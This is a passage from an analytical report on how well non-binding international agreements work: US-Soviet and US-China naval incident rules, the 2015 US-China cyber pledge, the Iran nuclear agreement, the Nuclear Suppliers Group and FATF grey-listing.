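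The agreement, which applied only on and over the high seas, worked less well where the two governments disagreed about the law. In February 1988 two American warships sailed through waters off Crimea that the Soviet Union claimed as its territorial sea, to challenge the Soviet rule that foreign warships needed permission. Soviet frigates deliberately bumped both ships. The dispute ended in September 1989, when the two governments issued a joint statement that warships could pass through territorial seas without notice or permission.

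Moscow later signed similar agreements with other countries, and the European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO members that have one. Yet incidents increased again after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Stars and Stripes (2016) reported that at the 2016 review, American officers protested about Russian aircraft and ships that had come dangerously close, and both sides reaffirmed the agreement. Anthony, Su and Saalman (2023), in *Naval Incident Management in Europe, East Asia and South East Asia*, distinguish technical incidents, such as ships manoeuvring too close at speed, from political ones, in which a government uses the encounter to contest a legal claim. The 1972 rules are good at preventing technical incidents but do less to prevent political ones, because a pilot whose government has told him to send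 a message already knows he is too close.

### The 1998 agreement and the EP-3 collision

When the United States and China negotiated their own agreement in the 1990s, the American delegation avoided the phrase "incidents at sea" because it sounded like the Cold War, according to the U.S. Naval Institute. The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998 copied the yearly meetings of the U.S.-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement but not its detailed rules of behaviour. American officers hoped to use the meetings to work out procedures for ships and aircraft, while Chinese officers wanted to discuss the wider political dispute.

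On 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3, an aircraft that collects radio and radar signals, about seventy miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter pilot ejected but did not survive. The damaged EP-3 made an emergency landing on Hainan, where China held its crew for eleven days. Each government blamed the other's pilot.

The two militaries suspended most contacts for over a year, largely because of Pentagon restrictions. They still held a special meeting in Guam that September under the 1998 agreement, and a working group met in Beijing in December. The agreement gave them a forum to discuss the collision, but they could not settle whether the EP-3 should have been there. The plane was inside China's exclusive economic zone, the waters up to 200 nautical miles from the coast where a state controls fishing, oil and other resources. The United States and most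 other countries hold that foreign forces may operate there freely. China regards American surveillance in the zone as hostile and illegal.

### Why China gained less from safety rules

Redden and Saunders argue that the United States and China already had enough rules to prevent such accidents, including the international regulations on avoiding collisions at sea. They think China sometimes ignored those rules on purpose. China could not stop American surveillance flights by force without risking a war, but it could make them more dangerous with close passes that might end in a collision, so that Washington had to weigh each flight against the lives of its crew. A Chinese officer told American counterparts that his side cared about its people's safety, "but we care about national security more".

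A rule that made every encounter safe would have taken away China's main way of discouraging US surveillance flights, while the United States could have continued them at less risk. The Soviet Union had more to gain from such rules. By 1972 its ships and aircraft were spying off both American coasts and following American fleets around the world, where US forces could harass them in return, so the rules reduced the risks of surveillance for both sides. China had few comparable patrols to protect in 2001. Chinese officers also thought a collision was unlikely to lead to war, whereas Soviet and American leaders had feared that one could end in a nuclear exchange.

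Pedrozo, who worked on the 1998 negotiations, opposed giving China an agreement like the 1972 one. He expected Beijing to demand a minimum distance and use it to push American surveillance out of the zone. He also noted that a deal between navies would not cover the vessels causing most of the trouble. After 2001, Chinese military pilots generally intercepted American aircraft more safely, and civilian agencies took over much of the harassment at sea. In March 2009, two Chinese cargo ships tried to snag the sonar cable of the US surveillance ship Impeccable, then stopped in front of it.

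Redden and Saunders suggest that Washington could try to change China's calculation by offering fewer flights in return for Chinese cooperation elsewhere, or by harassing Chinese ships in distant waters. Reducing flights would address what China objects to, but the Pentagon would lose intelligence. Harassing ships would require American crews to break the safety rules they want China to follow.

### The 2014 rules and the intercept figures

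In April 2014 the navies of the western Pacific, including those of the US and China, adopted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea. It gives captains a common set of radio phrases and signals, and advises them not to point guns, missiles or targeting radar at ships they meet. That November the US and Chinese defence ministries signed two memoranda. One covers notice of major military activities. The other sets rules for encounters between ships, and the ministries extended it to aircraft in 2015. None of these texts is legally binding, and they did not settle the dispute over US surveillance in China's exclusive economic zone.

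They gave the two militaries the detailed rules that the 1998 agreement lacked, but did not reliably restrain Chinese pilots. In October 2023 the Pentagon said it had recorded more than 180 "coercive and risky" intercepts of American aircraft in two years, more than in the previous decade, and released photographs and videos of some. The Pentagon decided what counted as risky, and it published the total while pressing Beijing to resume military talks. Independent counts are much lower because most encounters never reach the press. Strating's *Assessing Military and Non-Military Incidents at Sea in the Asia-Pacific* found only 20 incidents between militaries in news reports from across the region between 2010 and 2022.

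China replies that the patrols are the real danger. When the two militaries met in Shanghai in April 2025, the Americans said they wanted fewer "unsafe and unprofessional" actions by Chinese forces. The Chinese defence ministry complained of American "reconnaissance, surveys and high-intensity drills" around China, according to AP's *US and Chinese military officials hold talks on maritime security*. Without patrols there would be nothing to intercept, but most intercepts are routine, so the patrols alone cannot explain why some Chinese pilots come dangerously close.

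American officials reported far fewer risky intercepts after Biden and Xi met in Woodside in November 2023. The rules had not changed, and the maritime safety talks, which China had suspended in 2022, did not resume until April 2024. The most likely explanation is that Chinese leaders wanted better relations with Washington and told their pilots to be more careful, an instruction they could later reverse.

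### Suspending talks as a bargaining tool

China suspended the talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. It had also cut military contacts in 2008 and 2010 over American arms sales to the island. Suspending talks is an attractive penalty for Beijing because Washington has usually worried more about accidents and wanted the meetings more. Beijing also loses little by suspending them and can easily resume them. But a suspension removes the means of discussing dangerous encounters when they are most likely. The 1998 agreement, though binding, did not prevent this. The Soviet navy would have lost more from such a suspension, since it valued its meetings with the Americans for their own sake.

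The US and Chinese militaries have met twice a year since April 2024, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*. The meetings have come to resemble the old Soviet reviews. In November 2025 officers discussed "typical cases" of encounters to help their crews behave more safely, Reuters' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says* reports. When they met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, they reviewed how both sides had applied the encounter rules and agreed on topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). That meeting and the Shenzhen summit the same week both went ahead despite the new American chip controls, but a dispute over Taiwan would be a harder test.

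The American delegation in Shanghai included the coast guard, but UA.News mentions only the navy on the Chinese side. Unless China's coast guard and maritime militia follow the same rules as its navy, Beijing can still use them to harass American ships.

In 2012 Redden and Saunders thought China's interests might move closer to America's over the next ten to fifteen years, as the Chinese navy operated farther from home. Chinese intelligence ships have since watched American exercises off Hawaii, so China now has some surveillance of its own to protect. Its objections to American surveillance have not changed much. After a working group in Hawaii in May 2026, the Chinese navy again condemned "close-in reconnaissance and harassment", according to Global Times' *Chinese, US militaries hold candid, constructive exchanges on air and maritime safety* (2026). American forces still patrol near China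 far more often than Chinese forces do near the United States, so safer encounters continue to benefit Washington more.

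## Two non-binding deals of 2015: the US-China cyber pledge and the Iran nuclear agreement

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not steal trade secrets online. They arranged no inspections, although such theft is usually harder to detect than a ship coming too close, and a company may not notice for months that a hacker has copied its designs. Two months earlier the Obama administration had joined another political commitment, the nuclear agreement with Iran, which had one of the most intrusive inspection systems a country has ever accepted. Neither deal held. American officials came to believe that China was secretly breaking the cyber pledge, and the United States openly left the Iran agreement in 2018, while inspectors were still reporting that Iran was within its limits.

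### What Obama and Xi promised

Washington put pressure on China over commercial hacking for more than a year before Xi made his promise. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese army officers with stealing from American companies, and in April 2015 Obama authorised sanctions on hackers. At the end of August, Fortune (2015) relayed a Washington Post report that officials were debating "unprecedented economic sanctions" on Chinese companies and individuals. Xi was due in Washington within weeks for his first state visit. On 16 September Obama called the alleged theft "an act of aggression that has to stop", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. By then Xi had sent Meng Jianzhu, who oversaw domestic security in China, for talks that lasted all night. Fortune (2015) reported that the administration had put the sanctions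 on hold but could still impose them later.

The White House's *President Xi Jinping's State Visit to the United States* (2015) records a promise by both governments not to "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property", including trade secrets and other confidential business information, to give companies a competitive advantage. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Outcome list of President Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States* (2015) has almost the same wording, so the two governments could not later disagree about the text, as they could after Shenzhen.

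The promise left each side a lot of room. It did not cover spying on governments or armies. Because of the word "knowingly", a government did not break the promise if it was unaware of what hackers on its territory were doing, and Obama accepted that Xi could not guarantee the behaviour of 1.3 billion people. A theft also had to be meant to help companies, and the victim would rarely know what the thief did with the files. If a Chinese hacker copied an American company's navigation software, for example, the Chinese government might want it for missiles, for airliners or for both.

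In the White House's *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (2015), Obama asks of the cyber pledge, "are words followed by actions?" and says he will keep sanctions available. Xi says that China opposes the theft of commercial secrets and will take seriously any information the Americans provide.

### The follow-up talks and the G20

The two governments created a ministerial dialogue on cybercrime, to meet twice a year. The American co-chairs, Lynch and Johnson, called it "a means of ensuring that these commitments are upheld". Its task was to review how quickly and how well each side answered the other's requests for help with investigations. If an American company suspected Chinese spies, the FBI could ask China to investigate, but nobody could inspect a Chinese intelligence agency. China's delegation to the first meeting included the Ministry of State Security,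 its main civilian spy agency, according to the Department of Justice's *First U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2015).

At that meeting, in December 2015, the ministers agreed on guidelines for making and answering requests, and left the rules for a hotline until the next round. In the Department of Justice's *Third U.S.-China High-Level Joint Dialogue on Cybercrime and Related Issues* (2016), the two sides welcomed the launch of the hotline, more than fourteen months after the presidents had agreed to set it up. They also repeated the promise on trade secrets and recommended meeting once a year instead of twice. American and Chinese officials reaffirmed the trade-secrets promise in October 2017, under Trump. The dialogue therefore survived a change of president, unlike the AI talks of 2024, but it did not give either side a better view of what the other's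 hackers were doing.

China made a similar promise to Britain in October 2015. The next month, the G20 leaders affirmed that no country should conduct or support such theft. The White House's *G-20 Summit in Antalya, Turkey* (2015) presents the G20 statement as building on the deal between Obama and Xi. The G20 set up no monitoring, but other governments could now accuse China of breaking a promise to them as well as to Washington.

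### What FireEye counted

The best public evidence on whether China kept the promise comes from *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. FireEye reviewed 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. Between early 2013 and mid-2016, it identified 262 network compromises by these groups, defined as successful remote entries into a victim's network. Of these, 182 affected organisations in the United States, and the other 80 were spread over 25 other countries. The count did not measure how much the intruders stole.

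FireEye recorded more than 70 intrusions in April 2014 but fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported, citing security executives and government advisers, that China appeared to be keeping the pledge. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before Xi's visit. Intrusions dropped again just before he arrived, and FireEye thought China might have arranged this to avoid bad publicity.

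Thirteen groups still broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. Their targets included an American aerospace company, a healthcare organisation and semiconductor firms. In several cases FireEye saw the intruders collect passwords or install hidden ways back into the network, but did not see them take any data. The intrusions do not prove a breach of the pledge, but they are hard to reconcile with a Chinese government order to leave foreign companies alone.

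FireEye could count only the intrusions that its customers' systems and its own investigations revealed. The American blog emptywheel pointed out that the numbers might also rise later as companies discovered old intrusions. FireEye's investigators found that intruders discovered in 2015 had typically been inside a network for about five months. That delay would make the count for early 2016 too low, but it is unlikely to explain a decline that had started two years earlier.

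### Compliance, stealth and reorganisation

The hacking began to decline at about the time the United States charged the five army officers, before the September 2015 pledge, so the pledge alone does not explain the decline. The timing suggests that Beijing was responding to American pressure and then promised to stop something it had already begun to cut back. The pledge may still have kept intrusions low after the threat of sanctions had eased, but nobody can tell from FireEye's figures what would have happened without it. Kevin Mandia, who ran FireEye, thought several causes had contributed, including the sanctions threat, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*. An American official told reporters that the government was not ready to say China was complying fully.

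Chinese hackers may instead have become better at hiding. FireEye described the remaining threat as "less voluminous but more focused". But if stealth explained the whole decline, many groups should have changed their methods around the same time, and FireEye found no sign of this. One group used the same tools against chemical companies from mid-2014 to June 2016. Another replaced its tools only after somebody published a report about them.

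A later case gives more support to the stealth explanation. American prosecutors alleged in 2018 that the group APT10 had broken into companies that manage other businesses' computer systems, then used that access to reach their clients. One such break-in can give hackers access to dozens of networks, and the clients may see only what looks like routine maintenance. The number of detected intrusions could therefore fall faster than the amount of theft.

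Xi was also reorganising the armed forces and wanted hacking units under central control, while his anti-corruption campaign targeted officials who used state resources for their own purposes. An officer selling stolen designs to a local company would have had good reason to stop, whatever Xi promised Obama. However, the new military branch responsible for cyber operations was created only on 31 December 2015, so it cannot have started a decline that began in 2014, though earlier reforms might have. The reorganisation may also have moved some of the work to civilian spies. The hackers whom the United States charged in 2014 were army officers, while the two it charged in 2018 as members of the group APT10 were accused of working with the Ministry of State Security. These are only two cases, though, and APT10 had allegedly been active since 2006, long before the reorganisation.

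Chinese hacking probably did decline, though better concealment may have made the drop look larger than it was. American pressure and Xi's reforms explain the start of the decline better than the pledge does. The pledge itself therefore probably did little to constrain China, although the threat of sanctions that helped produce it may have done more.

### The accusations of 2018

The Trump administration accused China of breaking its 2015 pledge. In a March 2018 memorandum that ordered work on tariffs, the White House (2018) said China conducted and supported theft from the networks of American companies. In a report summarised by Asia Times, the US Trade Representative concluded that the theft had continued despite the agreement. Later that year the Trade Representative said the theft had grown in "frequency and sophistication", according to FreightWaves' *USTR*.

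Other American officials were more cautious. In July 2018 the State Department said only that it was "monitoring" China's adherence and might look for opportunities to continue the dialogue (Mitchell 2018, *State Dept. 'monitoring China's adherence' to '15 agreement on espionage*). The Trade Representative had a reason to state the case against China strongly because he was seeking to justify tariffs, while the diplomats wanted to keep further talks possible.

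In December 2018 the Department of Justice charged two alleged members of APT10, Zhu Hua and Zhang Shilong. Deputy Attorney General Rod Rosenstein said China "may not intend to live up to its promises", according to The Jakarta Post's *US indicts Chinese govt hackers over attacks in 12 countries* (2018). Britain's foreign secretary, Jeremy Hunt, accused China of breaking both its 2015 promise to Britain and the G20 commitment. The Chinese government denied any role in such attacks. The two men did not come to the United States to face trial, so no court has tested the evidence.

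China did not need to renounce the pledge, because it could deny having broken it. The United States had also lost some of the leverage that helped it obtain the pledge. Once the United States had imposed tariffs over a long list of grievances, China could not expect to get them lifted just by stopping the hacking.

### The limits on Iran's nuclear programme

At the September 2015 news conference, Obama and Xi also called on everyone to implement the Iran nuclear agreement in full. Iran had concluded the agreement, officially the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in Vienna that July with the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and the EU. Iran said its nuclear programme was peaceful, but the other parties feared Iran was moving towards a bomb.

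Much of the agreement concerned enrichment, which uses fast-spinning machines called centrifuges to raise the share of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power stations need uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons generally need about 90%. In return for relief from sanctions, Iran agreed to:

- enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% for fifteen years;
- keep no more than 300 kilograms of enriched uranium for fifteen years, down from about 10,000;
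- enrich with no more than 5,060 centrifuges for ten years, after installing about 19,000;
- remove the core of a reactor at Arak that could have made plutonium for weapons.

American officials estimated that these limits would lengthen the time Iran needed to make enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. If Iran tried, other governments would have time to notice and respond.

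The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, monitored Iran's enrichment plants with cameras, electronic seals and instruments that measured enrichment. The agreement also called for it to monitor the production of centrifuge parts for twenty years and the supply of uranium from mines for twenty-five. To build a secret bomb, Iran would have needed a hidden enrichment plant and hidden supplies of centrifuges and uranium.

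Inspectors could also ask to visit sites that Iran had not declared. If Iran objected, a commission of the eight participants could decide by five votes. The United States, the three European governments and the EU together had five votes, so Russia and China could not block a visit. The process could take 24 days, and critics said this would give Iran time to clean up a site. Defenders replied that traces of uranium are very hard to remove. In 2019 inspectors did find traces at a warehouse in Tehran that Iran had emptied the year before. The critics' objection is stronger for weapons research that uses no uranium, such as computer modelling.

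### Kerry's reason and the Security Council resolution

Bradley and colleagues record that when Secretary of State John Kerry was asked in Congress why the Iran agreement was not a treaty, he said it had become "physically impossible" to get one through the Senate. A September 2015 vote supports his claim. 58 of the 100 senators voted to move ahead with a resolution rejecting the agreement, two short of the 60 needed. A treaty would have required as many as 67 votes in favour.

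The choice meant that the Iran deal might not outlast Obama's presidency, and Iran's leaders knew this when they agreed to it. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had written to them that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen".

The negotiators gave the deal some legal support through the UN Security Council, whose decisions can bind all members. In Resolution 2231, of 20 July 2015, the Council endorsed the agreement and arranged to lift its earlier sanctions on Iran. Any participant could complain to the Council of a serious breach, and the sanctions would return after thirty days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so this "snapback" procedure allowed a Western veto to restore the sanctions even if Russia and China, which normally use their vetoes to stop sanctions, objected.

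### From compliance to collapse

The sanctions relief took effect in January 2016, after the IAEA confirmed that Iran had completed the first steps. In its regular reports until May 2018, the agency found that Iran was carrying out its nuclear commitments. Inspectors twice found that Iran had slightly exceeded its limit of 130 tonnes of heavy water, which some reactors use, and Iran then sent the surplus abroad.

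Trump left the agreement on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions by November. He objected that its main limits would expire and that it did not restrain Iran's missiles or its support for armed groups. Israel had just revealed an archive of Iran's past work on nuclear weapons. The archive showed how much Iran had concealed, but none of this showed that Iran was exceeding the limits on enrichment. Inspectors later concluded that Iran had kept undeclared nuclear material or contaminated equipment at a Tehran warehouse until 2018.

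Iran stayed within the main limits for another year, while European governments tried to preserve some of the trade Iran had expected. Iran then abandoned the limits in stages, usually announcing each step. In July 2019 it exceeded the limits on its stockpile and enrichment. It began enriching to 20% in January 2021, restricted inspections the next month and reached 60% in April. By June 2025 it had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if enriched further.

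These figures are good evidence that the agreement constrained Iran, because the same government behaved very differently once it stopped receiving the benefits. They probably overstate the effect, since Iran was also using its stockpile to press for a new deal and might have built it up more slowly if there had never been an agreement.

In 2020 the United States tried to use snapback, arguing that the resolution still listed it as a participant. Thirteen of the Security Council's fifteen members rejected the attempt. By leaving the deal, the United States had lost its most convenient way to punish Iran through the UN.

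Britain, France and Germany still had the power to restore UN sanctions on Iran, known as snapback. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors. The three European governments began snapback on 28 August. On 19 September a Security Council resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received only four votes, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month, about three weeks before the snapback power was due to expire. Russia and China called the move invalid. China was buying most of Iran's exported oil, so its refusal to cooperate limited what the sanctions could achieve.

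### Hidden cheating and open exit

A government cheats when it secretly breaks a promise while hoping the other side will keep its own. It exits when it openly stops complying and accepts that the other side may do the same. The United States accused China of cheating on the cyber pledge, which neither government had formally left. The United States exited the Iran agreement first, and Iran then openly breached it. Remedies for one of these failures may do little about the other.

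| Remedy | Effect on hidden cheating | Effect on open exit |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Strong for enrichment plants, weak for stolen files | Show whether the other side was complying, but cannot keep anyone in |
| Threat of sanctions | Deters if the victim can identify the cheat | Deters a state that needs the other's trade, but worked poorly against the United States |
| Automatic return of UN sanctions | Useful once inspectors have evidence | Applied to Iran but not to the United States |
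| Treaty form | Makes an accusation clearer, but does not detect cheating | May delay exit through a notice period |
| Support from both main parties at home | Little effect | Raises the political cost of leaving |

Inspectors would have struggled to police the cyber pledge. Enriching uranium takes large plants and leaves traces, but copying a file leaves the original where it was. A government also cannot open its spy agency's computers to a rival without exposing the agency's legitimate work. The United States could use indictments and sanctions, but only after it had identified the thieves and persuaded others that they worked for the state. A US-China promise not to steal AI models would be hard to police for the same reasons. If worded like the 2015 pledge, it would cover the copying that the White House complained of in April 2026 only if Beijing had knowingly supported that copying.

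Stricter inspections of Iran would not have kept the United States in the agreement, because Trump's main complaints were about what it left out and when it would end. A treaty might not have kept him in either. In 2019 he took the United States out of a nuclear missile treaty with Russia after six months' notice, without a Senate vote. Winning votes for a treaty might have mattered more than its legal form. An Iran treaty would have needed at least 21 Republican senators to reach 67 votes, and some of them might have defended it when a Republican president wanted to leave. But Obama could not find those votes, so insisting on a treaty would probably have meant no agreement at all.

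The order of concessions also affects how easily a party can leave. Before it received sanctions relief, Iran shipped about eleven tonnes of enriched uranium to Russia and filled the core of the Arak reactor with concrete. Trump could restore American sanctions with a signature, while Iran needed years to rebuild its stockpile, though the thousands of centrifuges it kept in storage gave it some protection. China would face a similar risk if it dismantled AI data centres in return for licences to buy American chips, because Washington could cancel the licences long before China could replace the data centres.

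## Non-binding rules enforced through national law and markets: nuclear suppliers and money laundering

The cyber pledge depended on orders inside China that no outsider could check, and the Iran agreement needed an American president willing to keep waiving sanctions. Two older sets of non-binding rules depend much less on leaders' month-to-month wishes. Export licensing officers routinely apply the guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG). Banks screen customers using standards and public lists from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. The United States, China and Russia have all belonged to both bodies. The rules have changed what many companies and governments do, but they have been least reliable when one of those three countries badly wanted an exception.

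### Why nuclear exporters formed a group

In May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device containing plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. Other exporters realised that their own customers could do the same. The next year seven suppliers, including the United States, the Soviet Union and France, began meeting in London to agree on conditions for nuclear sales. They never wrote a treaty, but on 11 January 1978 eight governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union, sent the IAEA similar letters about their nuclear exports, according to the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978).

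This informality had a precedent in the Zangger Committee. Suppliers had set it up in 1971 to agree on which exports were restricted by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most countries have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The committee's members agreed that its decisions would not be legally binding, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026). A group outside the treaty also suited France, a major supplier that had not joined the NPT.

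The NSG has two control lists. The "trigger list" covers items made specially for nuclear use, such as reactors and enrichment plants, and selling one triggers a requirement for IAEA inspections in the buyer's country. The dual-use list covers goods that also have ordinary industrial uses. Members added it in 1992, after more than a decade of inactivity, because Iraq had bought such goods for a secret weapons programme despite belonging to the NPT. That year they also agreed to sell trigger-list items only to countries that accept inspections of all their nuclear activities, with an exception for the five nuclear-weapon states that the NPT recognises. That rule shut out India, Pakistan and Israel, which had never joined the treaty.

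The Nuclear Suppliers Group describes its workings in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). Its 48 member governments, which have included China since 2004, decide by consensus. The group has no formal secretariat or general budget. Japan's mission in Vienna distributes its documents, and the United States runs its information-sharing system. The guidelines are not legally binding, but members commit to applying them through national legislation.

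For an exporter, the guidelines are therefore ordinary law. The US Commerce Department, for example, amended its control list to match NSG decisions from 2005, 2012 and 2013, as Visual Compliance's *Implementation of understandings reached at the 2005, 2012, and 2013 Nuclear Suppliers* records. An American company that ships a listed item without the necessary licence can be prosecuted at home, even though the United States would not breach international law by ignoring the guideline. Adopting the decisions into national law can be slow, and the department took at least eight years to act on the one from 2005.

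### From application to refusal

A trading company in a country with uninspected nuclear plants might order 500 pressure gauges from a Japanese manufacturer and say they are for a computer chip factory. Such factories use these gauges, but so do plants that enrich uranium in centrifuges.

1. The manufacturer checks the gauge against Japan's control list, which follows the NSG's, and finds that it needs a licence.
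2. It applies to the Japanese government, naming the buyer, the final user and the purpose.
3. A licensing officer checks whether the chip factory exists, whether it could need 500 gauges and whether another member has already refused this buyer.
4. The factory's address turns out to be a freight warehouse, so the officer refuses the licence.
5. Japan notifies the other members of the refusal.
6. The buyer tries a German manufacturer. A German officer finds the notice, and Germany must consult Japan before it approves the sale.

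Germany may still approve the sale, because the NSG does not decide on licence applications as a group. But the notice helps with a collaboration problem, in which each government would like the others to turn away a suspicious buyer while its own companies take the order. Once notified, Germany cannot claim ignorance, and Japan has some assurance that the sale its manufacturer lost did not simply go to a competitor. A Nuclear Suppliers Group (2012) amendment also asks suppliers to be especially restrained with sensitive nuclear exports to a country where more than one member has active refusals against local entities.

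None of these steps requires a minister to act. A government that wanted to let the gauges through would have to overrule its own officials, which is harder than failing to act on a promise. Since 2004 the guidelines have also called for controls on unlisted goods that may be meant for a nuclear weapons programme, so a buyer cannot avoid controls simply by ordering a slightly inferior gauge.

Smugglers can still lie about the final user. In 2016 an American court sentenced Sihai Cheng, a Chinese businessman, to nine years in prison for helping to send Iran more than 1,000 American-made gauges of this kind. His associates had obtained export licences under false pretences.

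The NSG says that members have refused few requests from NPT parties, and that almost all refusals concerned countries with uninspected nuclear programmes. The small number of refusals is weak evidence about the group's effect, because companies that expect a refusal may never apply, and most buyers of industrial equipment do not want a bomb.

### The exemption for India

The exception made for India provides better evidence. In July 2005 the United States agreed to resume civilian nuclear trade with India, which the 1992 rule prohibited. It then spent three years persuading the other NSG members to make an exception. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out almost to the end, but in September 2008 the group agreed by consensus to allow sales to Indian civilian plants under IAEA inspection. India had promised to separate its civilian plants from its military ones, continue its moratorium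 on nuclear tests and follow the NSG's guidelines for its own exports.

India's reactors were then running at about half their capacity, largely because of a uranium shortage. Within months French and Russian companies had contracts to supply fuel. Russia also signed an agreement it had put off the year before to build more reactors. India and its suppliers had wanted to do business all along, so the guidelines had evidently constrained Russia, a nuclear-armed great power, at some cost to its reactor industry.

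Supporters of the exemption said it would bring more Indian reactors under inspection and reward a country that had not spread its weapons technology. Critics answered that India could burn imported uranium in its power stations and save its own for bombs. They also thought it odd to make the first such exception for the country whose test had led to the group's creation. Both sides had a point, but the critics were right that other governments would cite the precedent.

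Consensus has since worked against India. India and Pakistan have both applied for membership, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation says the group has turned them down each time because they are outside the NPT. China has been the most prominent opponent of India's bid. It could thus still cite a rule that another great power had persuaded the group to relax as a reason to keep India out.

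### China's reactors in Pakistan

China has supplied reactors to Pakistan without ever asking the NSG for an exemption. When it joined the group in 2004, it was already helping Pakistan with two reactors at Chashma, and members accepted that it would finish them under an existing agreement. China has since built two more at Chashma and two large ones near Karachi, and it began another at Chashma in December 2024. Pakistan does not accept inspections of all its nuclear activities. Chinese officials have argued that the older agreement covers the later reactors at Chashma, and have stressed that IAEA inspectors can visit each plant. American officials said in 2010 that the new sales would need an exemption like India's.

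The NSG could do little about it. The group acts by consensus, so China can veto any statement against itself, and the group has no penalties to impose. Export licensing didn't prevent the sale either, because Chinese state companies built the reactors with the backing of the government that issues the licences. National export law is good at stopping companies from selling what their government wants to withhold, but it doesn't stop sales the government supports.

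The guidelines may still have influenced how China handled the sales. China put the reactors under inspection, which makes it hard for Pakistan to divert their fuel to weapons, and it has felt a need to offer a legal argument for the sales. These constraints are modest compared with what the rule requires.

### How the FATF's lists reach banks

The G7 countries created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989, when drug money was their main worry. Russia joined in 2003 and China in 2007. The FATF has about forty members, and most other countries belong to regional groups that have promised to follow the same standards. The standards are forty "recommendations" that are not legally binding, such as making terrorist financing a crime and requiring banks to identify their customers.

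Experts from other governments periodically grade each country's laws and, increasingly, how well those laws work. A country with enough failing grades can be publicly listed if it does not improve in time. The "grey list" names countries that have agreed to fix their problems under closer monitoring. The "blacklist" names countries that the FATF considers high-risk, and the FATF calls on other countries to treat them with special caution.

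Grey-listing itself imposes no restrictions. Suppose a furniture maker in Panama is waiting for payment from a German shop when Panama goes on the list. The shop's bank raises its risk score for Panama, and an employee asks for invoices and the names of the furniture maker's owners, so the payment arrives a week late. If the bank has few Panamanian customers, it may decide that the checks cost more than the business is worth and stop serving them.

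Banks do this because their own regulators punish them for handling criminal money. Julia Morse, a political scientist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, said in a talk for the UCLA Burkle Center that these fines came to nearly $2 billion in 2021. The grey list gives banks a simple, respectable way to judge which countries are risky. Banks then press governments in listed countries to comply. In the Philippines, companies that handle money sent home by workers abroad were among those calling for new laws.

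### Listing and new laws

Fewer than ten countries had made terrorist financing a crime in 2001. By 2009 about twenty had strong laws against it, and by 2015 more than a hundred did. Morse compared how quickly countries listed by the FATF and unlisted countries passed such laws, starting with the first list under the current system in February 2010. After 60 months, almost all listed countries had a strong law, compared with about 25% of unlisted ones. She estimates that listed countries were eight times more likely to adopt one.

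The FATF lists the countries with the weakest rules, yet these countries overtook richer ones with abler bureaucracies, including Germany and Brazil. Listing therefore probably caused many of the new laws. But governments also knew exactly which laws they had to pass to get off the list, and some faced direct diplomatic pressure. *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (Morse 2019) attributes much of the effect to banks moving money away from listed countries. Morse added in her talk that countries that depend heavily on cross-border banking complied fastest, which fits that explanation.

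Researchers disagree about how much money moves when a country is grey-listed. In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, an International Monetary Fund working paper, Kida and Paetzold (2021) used quarterly data for 2000 to 2017. Their main analysis covered 81 mostly emerging and developing economies, of which 28 had been on the grey list. Capital also leaves countries for other reasons, such as higher American interest rates, so they had to consider 2,842 control variables, including variants and combinations. They used a statistical method that selects the variables that best predict capital flows and those that best predict listing, then includes both sets in an ordinary regression.

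They found that capital inflows were lower by 7.6% of quarterly GDP in the quarters around a listing, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4.6% to 10.5%. An economy that produces $100 billion a quarter would receive $7.6 billion less in each of those quarters. The estimate ranged from 4.8% to 8.2% depending on how many quarters before and after the announcement they included. Only about 0.7% of their observations came from listing episodes, so a few unusual countries could strongly influence the result.

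Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) give a newer and much lower estimate in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, where they found that inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. They also compared short periods just before and after the FATF published its decisions and found a sudden drop of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points, which slow economic decline could not easily explain. Countries that left the list recovered only 40% to 70% of the lost inflows, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have cut.

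Morse's estimate that lending by foreign banks falls by about 15% is less secure, because it rests on only ten listed countries. When other researchers repeated the analysis with many more countries, the estimated fall shrank to 2% or 3% and was no longer statistically significant. They noted that banks use dozens of other lists and buy detailed profiles of individual clients, so the FATF's list may add little. On this view, governments pass laws because they fear a financial penalty that is small or does not exist. The newest estimates suggest a real but moderate loss, though a finance minister who expected a large one would still have reason to act.

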